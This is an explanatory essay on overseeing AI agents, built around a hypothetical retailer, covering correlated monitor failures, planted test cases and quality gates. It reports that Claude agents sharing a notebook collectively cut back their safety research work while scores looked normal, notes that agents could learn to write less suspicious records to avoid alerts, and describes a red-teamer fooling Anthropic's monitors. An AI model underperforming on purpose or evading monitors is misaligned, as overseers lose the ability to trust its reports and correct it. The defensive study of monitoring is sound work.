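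California's law does give the board one useful source of evidence. A large developer must let employees report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. An engineer who knew that a monitor had stopped reading some records could warn the board without going through a manager who had ignored her.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers' safety plans to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The state then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

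The White House accord of 29 September 2026 focuses on company boards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A committee can ask for evidence that managers would prefer not to collect. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it spreads the duty among several directors instead of giving it to one. Companies could strengthen it by naming the executive who must report each failed control to the committee.

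### A chief executive's yearly certificate

The American rule that deals most directly with automated monitors is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for stockbrokers that have direct access to exchanges or give it to their customers. These brokers must have controls that stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

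The rule covers the checks themselves, whereas most of the others start with the system that needs checking. It also requires direct control, so under a similar rule the retailer could not have left its threshold at the supplier's default and then claimed that the supplier had chosen it.

A certificate's usefulness depends on its wording and the work behind it. Knight Capital had to provide one in 2012, the year of its trading losses. The SEC's order found that the chief executive had certified only that the firm had processes in place for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. The order penalised the firm but not the chief executive, so the person who signs a certificate may face no personal penalty.

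A yearly certificate is also too infrequent to serve as supervision. The retailer's agents would take 36.5 million actions between two signatures, and its monitor would miss about 1,825 harmful ones. The benefit would come from the questions a careful executive asked before signing. If the retailer's chief operating officer had to certify that the monitor received every record it needed to detect a wrong payment, she would have a strong reason to have someone check. That person might have found the missing tracking numbers before the customer lost her $180.

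## How agents that monitor each other can all fail at once

After losing the coat and boots refunds, the retailer's chief operating officer might buy a second monitor. Suppose that it also misses 5% of harmful actions, and that its misses are independent of the first monitor's. Both monitors would then miss only 0.25% of harmful actions (5% of 5%). With 100 harmful actions a day, one would get through every four days instead of five every day. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this to one every 80 days.

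She should not rely on those figures. The coat refund record contained no tracking number, so a second monitor reading it would have missed the error too. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

The retailer could also avoid paying for a second monitor by using mutual monitoring, in which its refund agents check one another and no separate system or person checks them. But agents that share a model, instructions and records are likely to make the same mistakes.

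### Hubs, common causes and circular assurance

A hub is a component that all the other safeguards depend on. Suppose the retailer ran two independent monitors and had a supervising agent decide which of their alerts to send to a person. Together, the monitors would flag an average of 99.75 of the day's 100 harmful actions. If the supervising agent wrongly discarded 5% of those alerts, about 5.2 harmful actions a day would get through, slightly more than with one monitor and no supervising agent.

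A log feed can also be a hub, because if it stopped for a day, neither monitor would receive records or raise alerts. The retailer might not notice, just as Anthropic did not notice for months that its classifiers were not checking its contractors' traffic.

A common cause can affect safeguards that aren't connected. Two suppliers might build their monitors on the same language model, or both might write instructions that treat mismatched names as harmless. Both monitors would then approve the boots refund. An engineer can usually find a hub on a diagram of the system, but the diagram won't show that two models learned from the same text.

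*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a paper on investment management, describes 21 agents that build portfolios by different methods and review one another's work. It warns that if all the agents use one language model, their errors may be correlated in ways that peer review cannot fully detect. An investor who thought she had spread her money across 21 methods might have made "a single hidden bet". The portfolio calculations use fixed mathematical methods, so the danger is mainly in the reviewing.

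Circular assurance occurs when A is trusted because of B and B is trusted because of A, with no outside check on either. Suppose the refund agent writes "order match confirmed" in each record, and the monitor gives a low score to any refund with a confirmed match. The product team sees few alerts, concludes that the agent matches orders well, and lets it confirm more matches without further checks. But there are few alerts because the monitor relies on the agent's notes, and nobody has compared a parcel with an order to see whether those notes are correct.

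After a failure, the product team could truthfully say that the monitor had passed the refund, and the risk team could truthfully say that the agent had confirmed the match.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect of shared causes. They assume that a share of each safeguard's failures, written β (beta), affects all the safeguards at once, while the rest occur separately. If each monitor has a miss rate of p, the chance that two monitors both miss a harmful action is approximately:

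βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, so β is 0.2. With a miss rate of 5%, both monitors miss 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, of harmful actions because of that shared cause. Each monitor also misses 4% independently, so both miss the same action by coincidence 4% × 4% of the time, or 0.16%. Together they miss 1.16% of harmful actions, which is more than one a day instead of one every four days.

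The value of 0.2 is only illustrative. The table shows how many harmful actions would get through each day for several values of β, if each monitor misses 5% of them and an alert from any one monitor is enough to stop an action.

| β | Two monitors | Three monitors | Ten monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25 | 0.0125 | Practically none |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
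| 0.5 | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Even a β of 0.05 nearly doubles the number that two monitors both miss. With a β of 0.2, adding monitors cannot reduce the misses below 1%, because every monitor misses that 1% for the same reason. The retailer would have to remove the shared cause, for example by adding tracking numbers to the log.

This fixed minimum comes from the model's assumption that a shared cause always makes every monitor fail. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead represents each language model's tendency to err on a question as the sum of a factor common to all the models and noise specific to that model. A hard question makes every model more likely to fail, but one of them may still get it right.

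For the retailer, this approach gives a joint miss rate of about 1.2% for two monitors, 0.5% for three and 0.03% for ten, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the monitors' underlying tendencies to err. Extra monitors still help, but far less than they would if they were independent. The beta-factor model fits the coat case better, because no monitor could read the missing tracking number. The approach used here may fit the boots case better, because the names were in the record and a different monitor might have given the mismatch more weight.

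### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran each one on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

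Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, at least two students considered only one of the two angles at which this happens. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. People working separately can evidently make the same mistake because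 they find the same thing difficult.

Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments counted programs as correct whenever their outputs agreed. This circular test would have counted a shared error as a success, so it could only have made the programs look more reliable than they were.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. They had studied one small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused these critics of misdescribing it.

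The experiment produced enough joint failures to reject independence. Proving independence is much harder when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software on which lives depend. The retailer can more easily learn how often two monitors fail together, because it has about 100 harmful actions a day to study.

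Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 language models in five coding tools and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

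Using different suppliers gave little protection. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools, both programs failed at least one test. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed exactly the same tests. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. They needed the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

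The two studies disagree about how far the specification was to blame. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from an unclear specification. Ron and colleagues traced most errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although the mistake about circles looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry. The cause of a shared mistake affects who is responsible for it. If the retailer's returns policy is unclear about mismatched names, whoever wrote it should answer for the monitors' shared mistake. If the policy is clear and both monitors misapply it, the people to question are the monitors' suppliers and whoever chose them.

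### Language models that make the same mistakes

A retailer that buys two monitors will probably get two language models, which may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In another comparison, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

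Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing both monitors with the most accurate models available might therefore reduce the miss rate but increase the share of misses that the two monitors have in common.

These percentages don't estimate β. A monitor either flags a refund or doesn't, so two monitors that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. The retailer needs to know how often they are wrong about the same refund. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that random choice is an imperfect baseline, because one wrong answer may be much more plausible than the others.

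Another part of their study is closer to the monitor's job. Twenty models scored how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of those scores with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. But judging a CV is subjective, and if the human ratings were unusual, all the models would appear to be wrong in the same direction.

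Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models become more alike as they improve. They had to allow for the fact that good models agree often simply because they are often right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A simple measure of similarity subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible excess:

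(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probabilities each model assigned to its answers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, but the researchers could not establish its cause. They tested only multiple-choice questions, and the models are now at least a year and a half old.

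More recent evidence also suggests the overlap is large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models might already have seen made almost no difference. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, and predicting events is different from checking refunds, so the retailer should not assume its monitors' errors are as strongly correlated.

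If the two monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.77, together they would miss about 3.9 harmful actions a day, compared with five for one monitor, so the second would add little. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of human forecasters, they would miss about 1.2. That is close to the result with a β of 0.2, so the earlier example may have understated how many harmful actions the monitors would miss.

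Agreement between correlated models is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analyses panels of language models that judge other models' answers, and asks how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If n judges all have the same error correlation, ρ, a standard formula gives:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent judges, and adding more judges could never raise that above 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three judges are worth about 2.1, and the limit for a panel of any size is five. The retailer's head of risk should therefore ask how alike her monitors are before she relies on their agreement.

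Shared errors can also hide a monitor's true miss rate. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Kim's and Goel's studies both found that models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

The retailer could make this mistake if it counted the first monitor's misses by checking what the second monitor had flagged. With a correlation of 0.77, the second monitor would flag only about one of the first monitor's five daily misses. The retailer would then estimate the miss rate at about 1%, when the true rate was 5%. The more misses the two monitors had in common, the lower each one's estimated miss rate would be.

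### Agents that influence each other

Monitors built on different models can still fail together if they read each other's conclusions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this conformity bias in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a Gradient Institute report supported by the Australian government. They describe agents reinforcing each other's errors instead of evaluating the evidence independently, which produces a false consensus.

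They distinguish conformity from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. At the retailer, a monoculture would cause two monitors to score the boots refund too low even if neither received the other's score. With conformity, the second monitor would have flagged the refund on its own, but receiving the first monitor's score of 62 with the record might lead it to give a low score too. The retailer could reduce conformity by withholding the first score from the second monitor, but this would not reduce the risk from a monoculture.

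Conformity can also spread a mistake through agents with different jobs. Suppose the refund agent wrongly records that the parcel matches the order, a fraud agent reads this and records a low risk, and a customer-service agent reads both entries and tells the customer that the refund is complete. A person who later opens the file will find three entries that agree, but the second and third only repeat the first one's mistake. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", so testing each agent alone could miss this problem.

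Their report concerns organisations that, like the retailer, control all their own agents. Such an organisation can decide which agents may read one another's conclusions, and somebody should be responsible for that decision. Under the division of duties suggested for the retailer, that would naturally be the head of risk, who already decides which records the monitor reads.

### Why extra monitors can still help

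A second monitor can be useful even if it is not independent of the first. With a β of 0.2, it cuts the retailer's misses by about three-quarters, from five a day to 1.16. Critics of N-version programming showed that its benefits were smaller than promised, but they did not show that it had none.

Ron and colleagues tested this by forming every possible group of three from their 48 programs and taking the majority answer. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group could outvote. Voting removed most of the isolated errors, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. The others failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which points to one fault that voting could not remove because at least two of the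 three programs shared it.

The value of extra monitors to the retailer also depends on how it combines their alerts. If people reviewed every refund that either of two monitors flagged, false alarms would also increase. With a β of 0.2 for both kinds of error, there would be about 1,890 alerts a day instead of 1,094. Reviewing the extra alerts would add about $1,330 a day in wages, or roughly $345 for each additional harmful action caught, which is more than the $180 saved by catching it.

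The retailer could instead run three monitors and alert a person only when at least two flagged the same refund. On the same assumptions, about 1.5 harmful actions a day would get through instead of five, and there would be about 219 false alarms instead of 999. The retailer would need four reviewers instead of 12, but would have to pay for two more monitors. If β were 0.77, the three monitors would miss about 3.9 harmful actions a day and raise about 771 false alarms, a much smaller improvement.

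Majority voting can make results worse if some models are much weaker than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors, though weaker models outvoting better ones may also have contributed.

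On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. That figure overstates the benefit of using several models, because one of 15 may sometimes be right by luck, and a user would not know which one to believe. But a monitor that can pass disagreements to a person does not need to settle the answer. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Sweden that used two separately written programs to control signals and turned the signals red if their results differed. The retailer could hold a refund when its monitors disagreed. This would delay some refunds that it owed, and it would still pay those that every monitor wrongly approved.

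### People who read the same summary

Human reviewers can also make the same errors as each other, so replacing a monitor with a person does not automatically remove a shared cause of failure. Knight and Leveson's students repeated each other's mistakes even though they worked separately. In Skitka's study, pairs working side by side missed about as many events as people working alone.

Suppose two reviewers examine each alert, and each wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones through their own mistakes. If those mistakes were independent, both reviewers would dismiss 1% of the real alerts. But suppose they both read a summary written by an AI model instead of the full record, and for 5% of the real alerts the summary leaves out the fact that shows the alert is real. Both reviewers would then dismiss about 6% of the real alerts, or nearly six of the 95 a day. Adding a third reviewer who reads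 the same summary would reduce this only to about 5%.

A person may still well notice something that two similar models have missed, if human errors are as loosely correlated as the forecasting figures suggest. This is more likely if the person can open the customer's message or check the carrier's tracking page. A reviewer who sees only the summary may have better judgement than the monitor but has no more evidence.

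### Who answers for a shared failure

A shared failure may be easier for the retailer to trace to a particular decision than two unrelated misses that coincide, because someone chose the log feed, wrote the instructions or bought a second monitor built on the same model as the first. Its head of risk should answer for those choices, and she should have asked both suppliers which models and data their products used.

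The head of risk may not get a complete answer, because suppliers often treat such details as confidential. A supplier could also replace its model after the sale, leaving two monitors that once used different models running on the same one. She could write the contract so that the supplier must tell her about such a change. If the supplier then failed to do so, it would be more accountable than she would.

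Having several monitors could also make the people responsible for them less careful. Each supplier might assume that the other monitor would catch a difficult case, and reviewers might dismiss an alert more readily if only one monitor had raised it. The head of risk should not accept "the other monitor passed it" as an explanation from either supplier, or offer it to the customer. Both monitors read the same incomplete record, so the retailer had no second check on where the $180 went.

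## How to check that a monitor works

If the retailer's monitor raises no alerts about returned coats for a week, the agents may have matched every coat to the right order, or the monitor may have stopped receiving the records. If the agents take 1,000 actions a day on coat returns, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% should raise about 70 false alarms in a week even when the agents make no errors, so complete silence suggests a fault. This check doesn't work for a monitor that rarely raises false alarms, or for one that keeps raising them while missing the real errors.

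While Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running on contractor traffic, the only sign was an absence of alerts. Anthropic published a risk report during that time, in February 2026, but the report did not cover contractor traffic. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next report, describes how Anthropic later searched the conversations. The model Claude Sonnet 5 scanned them, and people then examined 62 that it had marked as high-risk.

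### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

The most direct check is to have a person examine some of the actions the monitor did not flag. Suppose the head of risk's staff check 300 of these, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If 1% of unflagged actions were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, the staff can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, after n clean samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

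A rate of 1% would mean 989 harmful actions among the 98,906 that the monitor leaves unflagged each day, but the retailer has only about 100 harmful actions a day in total. Even if the monitor missed all 100, a sample of 300 unflagged actions would contain none of them about 74% of the time. A clean sample of that size is therefore almost no evidence that the monitor is working.

To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the retailer would have to check about 30,000 actions and find none harmful. At a minute each, this would take 500 hours and cost $10,000 in wages. The retailer would probably find a harmful action anyway, because with five misses a day, a sample of that size would contain one or two on average, and would contain none only about 22% of the time.

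The head of risk can reduce the work by sampling only the kinds of action where harm occurs. Suppose 10,000 of the day's actions are payments, and all the harmful actions are among them. About one unflagged payment in 2,000 would then be harmful. Her staff would need to check about 6,000 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one, compared with about 60,000 actions if they sampled from all kinds. They could check 300 payments a day for 20 days, as long as nobody changed the agents or the monitor in the meantime.

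To catch an error like the coat refund, reviewers would also have to look up the carrier's tracking data, which would take longer than a minute.

### Planting cases with known answers

Random sampling is inefficient because nearly every action in the sample is harmless. The retailer could instead plant harmful cases, such as a fictitious refund to the wrong customer, and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 285 of 300, its detection rate is about 95%. Allowing for chance, it probably misses three to eight of every 100 harmful actions.

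That range is valid only as far as the planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose a tenth of the retailer's wrong refunds are like the coat refund, with nothing suspicious in the record, and the monitor misses all of them. If the test included no such cases, the monitor could catch 95% of the planted cases but only about 86% of the real wrong refunds. It would miss 14 or 15 a day, while the head of risk would believe it missed five.

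Realistic cases take work to create because each planted refund needs a customer, an order and a parcel, as well as software that stops the money from leaving the retailer's account. If every fictitious customer had a new account, the monitor might flag the cases for that reason alone. The retailer should also plant some unusual but harmless refunds, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all 300 harmful cases.

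Developers run similar tests before release, but cases planted in live traffic can test the whole path from the log to the reviewer. Suppose the monitor flags 285 of 300 planted cases, a second automated check wrongly discards 14 of those alerts, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 27 of the rest. Someone recognises the problem in only 244 cases, or 81%. The chief operating officer should be given this figure rather than the monitor's own score of 95%, which leaves out the alerts that were wrongly dropped later.

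*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds gaps in what AI companies publish about their monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but not how many then pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

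A company can also mistake a test of one part for a test of the whole. Anthropic first published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April and corrected it three days later to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

Unlike test cases written in advance, a human attacker can adapt when a monitor catches them. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thinks that current models would find this very hard to do, because monitors can often examine their reasoning. This is less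 reassuring for the retailer, whose monitor reads only refund records.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used planted cases to test people rather than automated systems. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If the officer misses a planted image, a message appears (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Planted images also let officers see threats more often, which matters because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see.

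*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more planted images also found more of the real items, and a score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

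However, officers did better on the planted images than on the covert tests, of which they passed 79%. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who finds 90% of planted images to find 90% of real threats. In earlier research at an international airport, officers judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Scores on the planted images were more useful for comparing officers, or following their performance over time, than for estimating how many threats got through.

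Even comparing officers with one another took many images. In the first six months, each officer needed to see about 93 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill. In the last six months, each needed to see 189. Average scores had risen, which left smaller differences between officers to measure. The researchers could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

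The retailer could use the same method to test its 12 reviewers. Each reads about 91 alerts in a shift, so if 3% were planted, she would see about 100 planted alerts in 37 shifts. That might be enough to compare groups of reviewers. But for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard, which required 159 to 324 images at the airport. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss a reviewer for missing two planted alerts in a week.

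### Rewarding a monitor for being right

The economist David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) explains how planted cases could give a monitor a reason to check when nobody else can see whether they are checking. A 2010 draft gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. Bob has no reason to count if Ann pays him a fixed wage, and if she pays a bonus for every mismatch, he can report one without counting.

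In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that the money is correct. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

In the formal version, an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson:

1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ, and to shirk the rest of the time.
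2. Robinson can check on Friday, which costs him effort worth $1, or rest.
3. He then reports that Friday worked or that Friday shirked.
4. If the report matches the owner's secret instruction, Robinson receives 1/μ dollars for "worked" or 1/(1 − μ) dollars for "shirked". If it does not match, he receives nothing.

If Robinson checks, his expected payment is μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ), or $2, which leaves $1 after the cost of his effort. If he rests and always gives the same answer, he can also expect $1, so a slightly larger reward would make checking the better choice. In the full model, the owner also saves money by asking Robinson to check only some of the time.

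The scheme becomes expensive when planted violations are rare. If the owner tells Friday to shirk one time in 20, Robinson earns $20 for catching him. If the owner does so one time in 1,000, the reward has to be $1,000. Rahman acknowledges that real employers may be unable to pay that much. The scheme also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner's instruction was, because both can then avoid work.

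This argument seems to require an endless chain of monitors, each checking the one before. Rahman replies that if no planted violation could ever expose a shortcut, the shortcut must produce the same reports as proper checking and so detect real violations equally well. That works for Robinson because Friday really does shirk when told to. It would work for the retailer only if the planted refunds covered every kind of real error, because a monitor that ignores tracking numbers can pass any test in which tracking numbers don't matter.

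Several of Rahman's assumptions fail for software. A fixed rule or a classifier wants neither money nor rest, so a reward cannot make it try harder. Developers can train a model with rewards, but they do this before the model starts work, and the model may learn to satisfy the test. Robinson can find the truth if he makes the effort, but the retailer's monitor could not have read a tracking number that was missing from the log. Robinson cannot recognise a planted violation, but a model might detect that a test case looks artificial.

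The incentives still work on people, so the retailer could tie part of the monitor supplier's fee to how the monitor performs on secretly planted cases. As in Ann's bargain, the retailer should reward the supplier both for correct alerts and for not alerting when nothing is wrong. Otherwise the supplier could earn its fee by lowering the threshold for alerts.

Such a contract needs an honest person to enforce it. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians who monitor one another, have no ethical motives and can make corrupt bargains with their neighbours. He concludes that monitoring is impossible in such a chain unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. This case is deliberately bleak, since most employees do have ethical motives. But if the head of risk chose the supplier, a bad test result would embarrass them both, and they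 might agree to blame the test. Someone other than the head of risk or the supplier should therefore plant the test cases and keep the answers.

### Making the checks more independent

The retailer can also reduce the ways one fault could disable both the monitor and the evidence of its failure. It has at least five options, and different people need the results.

| Measure | What it can reveal or prevent | Main cost | Who should receive the results |
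|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor from another model family | Mistakes specific to one kind of model | A second supplier and more alerts | Head of risk |
| Fixed rules for simple limits | Payments that break a known limit | Engineers' time and some wrongly delayed refunds | Head of refunds |
| Logs the agent cannot edit | Missing or altered records | Storage and another system to maintain | Head of risk and the internal auditor |
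| A signal that the monitor is running | A monitor that has stopped | Some unnecessary calls at night | Duty manager |
| A person who samples raw records | Errors that no automated check looks for | Wages and customers' privacy | Chief operating officer |

The retailer can test whether a monitor from another model family makes different mistakes by giving both monitors the same planted cases. Suppose each misses 15 of the 300. If their misses were independent, they would share fewer than one on average. If they shared ten, the second monitor would catch only five of the first one's misses, and β in the beta-factor model would be about two-thirds. The retailer might then do better to spend the money on tracking data than on a second monitor.

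Fixed rules are easier to check. An engineer can test a $500 limit with refunds of $500 and $500.01, and no explanation an agent writes in the record can change the result. But rules work badly where harmless exceptions are common. If 2% of 10,000 daily refunds were for parcels returned on behalf of a partner, a rule against mismatched names would delay 200 legitimate refunds.

To protect the logs, the retailer could have a separate service record each action before the agent takes it, in a file the agent cannot add to or delete from. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests a similar record and an automatic comparison of what entered a system and what came out. If the bank reported 10,000 payments and the monitor had read 9,400, the head of risk would know that the monitor had missed 600, but not whether any were harmful. The post also recommends that no switch for blocking should control logging,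 as one did in the fault at Anthropic.

Hearing nothing from a system is poor evidence that it is working. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a team of simulated helicopter pilots in which a scout called two others forward to attack. One of the two never received the message and stayed behind indefinitely. The others heard nothing from it and assumed it was following the plan.

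A regular message from the monitor would solve only part of this problem, because a program can send one without reading any records. It is better to plant an hourly test case that the monitor should certainly flag, and to call the duty manager if no alert arrives. At Anthropic, a check like this on the contractor traffic could have exposed the fault within hours. It would reveal little about subtle errors, because the test case has to be easy.

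Kaminka and Tambe found that human observers usually noticed such failures quickly, even when they didn't know the cause. People who read raw records can do the same. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes another case, in which several Claude agents on a safety research project shared a notebook. One agent had doubts about part of the task, decided to do only minor work on existing methods and wrote this in the notebook, and other agents followed its example. The automated scores still looked normal. After three days, someone thought progress was slow and found the explanation in the notebook.

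Reading raw records reduces the privacy of the people in them. At OpenAI, only interactions that appear problematic reach human reviewers, which the company argues limits wider human review, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If the retailer samples unflagged refunds, its staff will read the messages of customers who have done nothing unusual. The retailer could hide customers' names, but then nobody would notice a mismatch like the one on the boots return.

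### Who should see the results

The head of risk needs to know which planted cases the monitor missed so that she can have it repaired. The chief operating officer sets the threshold, so she needs the overall detection rate and its range. The internal auditor should plant the cases and send the results to both of them at the same time, so that neither can leave out a bad month's results.

The supplier should learn what kinds of error its monitor misses, but the auditor should keep some cases secret for the next test. The product team should also be careful about training the refund agents to avoid alerts, because the agents might learn to write less suspicious records while making the same mistakes. Because of this danger, Anthropic adapted a monitoring classifier for its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

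An outside assessor has less reason to protect anyone in the company, but the terms of the work can limit what it reports. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR let companies withdraw silently and remove non-public information, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. The companies could not veto the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. If the retailer hires an assessor, the two should agree before the first test that the board will receive the full results, including any that the head of risk disputes.

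## How quality gates reduce risk before agents run

The retailer's monitor can act only after an agent has prepared a wrong payment. If the agents prepared fewer wrong payments, fewer customers would lose money. A quality gate is a point that a system or change may not pass until stated evidence meets a stated threshold. The retailer could require every new version of its refund agents to pass one, and keep the old version running until the new one passed.

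### The five parts of a gate

A gate needs evidence, a threshold, a person who decides, a consequence for failing, and a rule about who may grant an exception. If the retailer leaves any of these undecided, its managers will settle it while arguing about a launch date.

| Part | The retailer's gate for a new version of the refund agents |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Results from replaying 10,000 past returns, with known correct answers, in a copy of the payment system |
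| Threshold | No more than 12 wrong payments |
| Decision | The chief operating officer, after reports from the heads of refunds and risk |
| Failure | The old version stays in use while the product team looks for the cause |
| Exception | Only the chief executive, in writing, for at most seven days |

Suppose again that the agents make 10,000 payments a day and that all 100 harmful actions are wrong payments, an error rate of 1%. The retailer wants to cut this to 0.2%, or 20 wrong payments a day. A version with an error rate of 0.2% would make about 20 mistakes in the replay and would have about a 4% chance of passing by making 12 or fewer. A version with a rate of 0.05% would make about five mistakes and would almost certainly pass.

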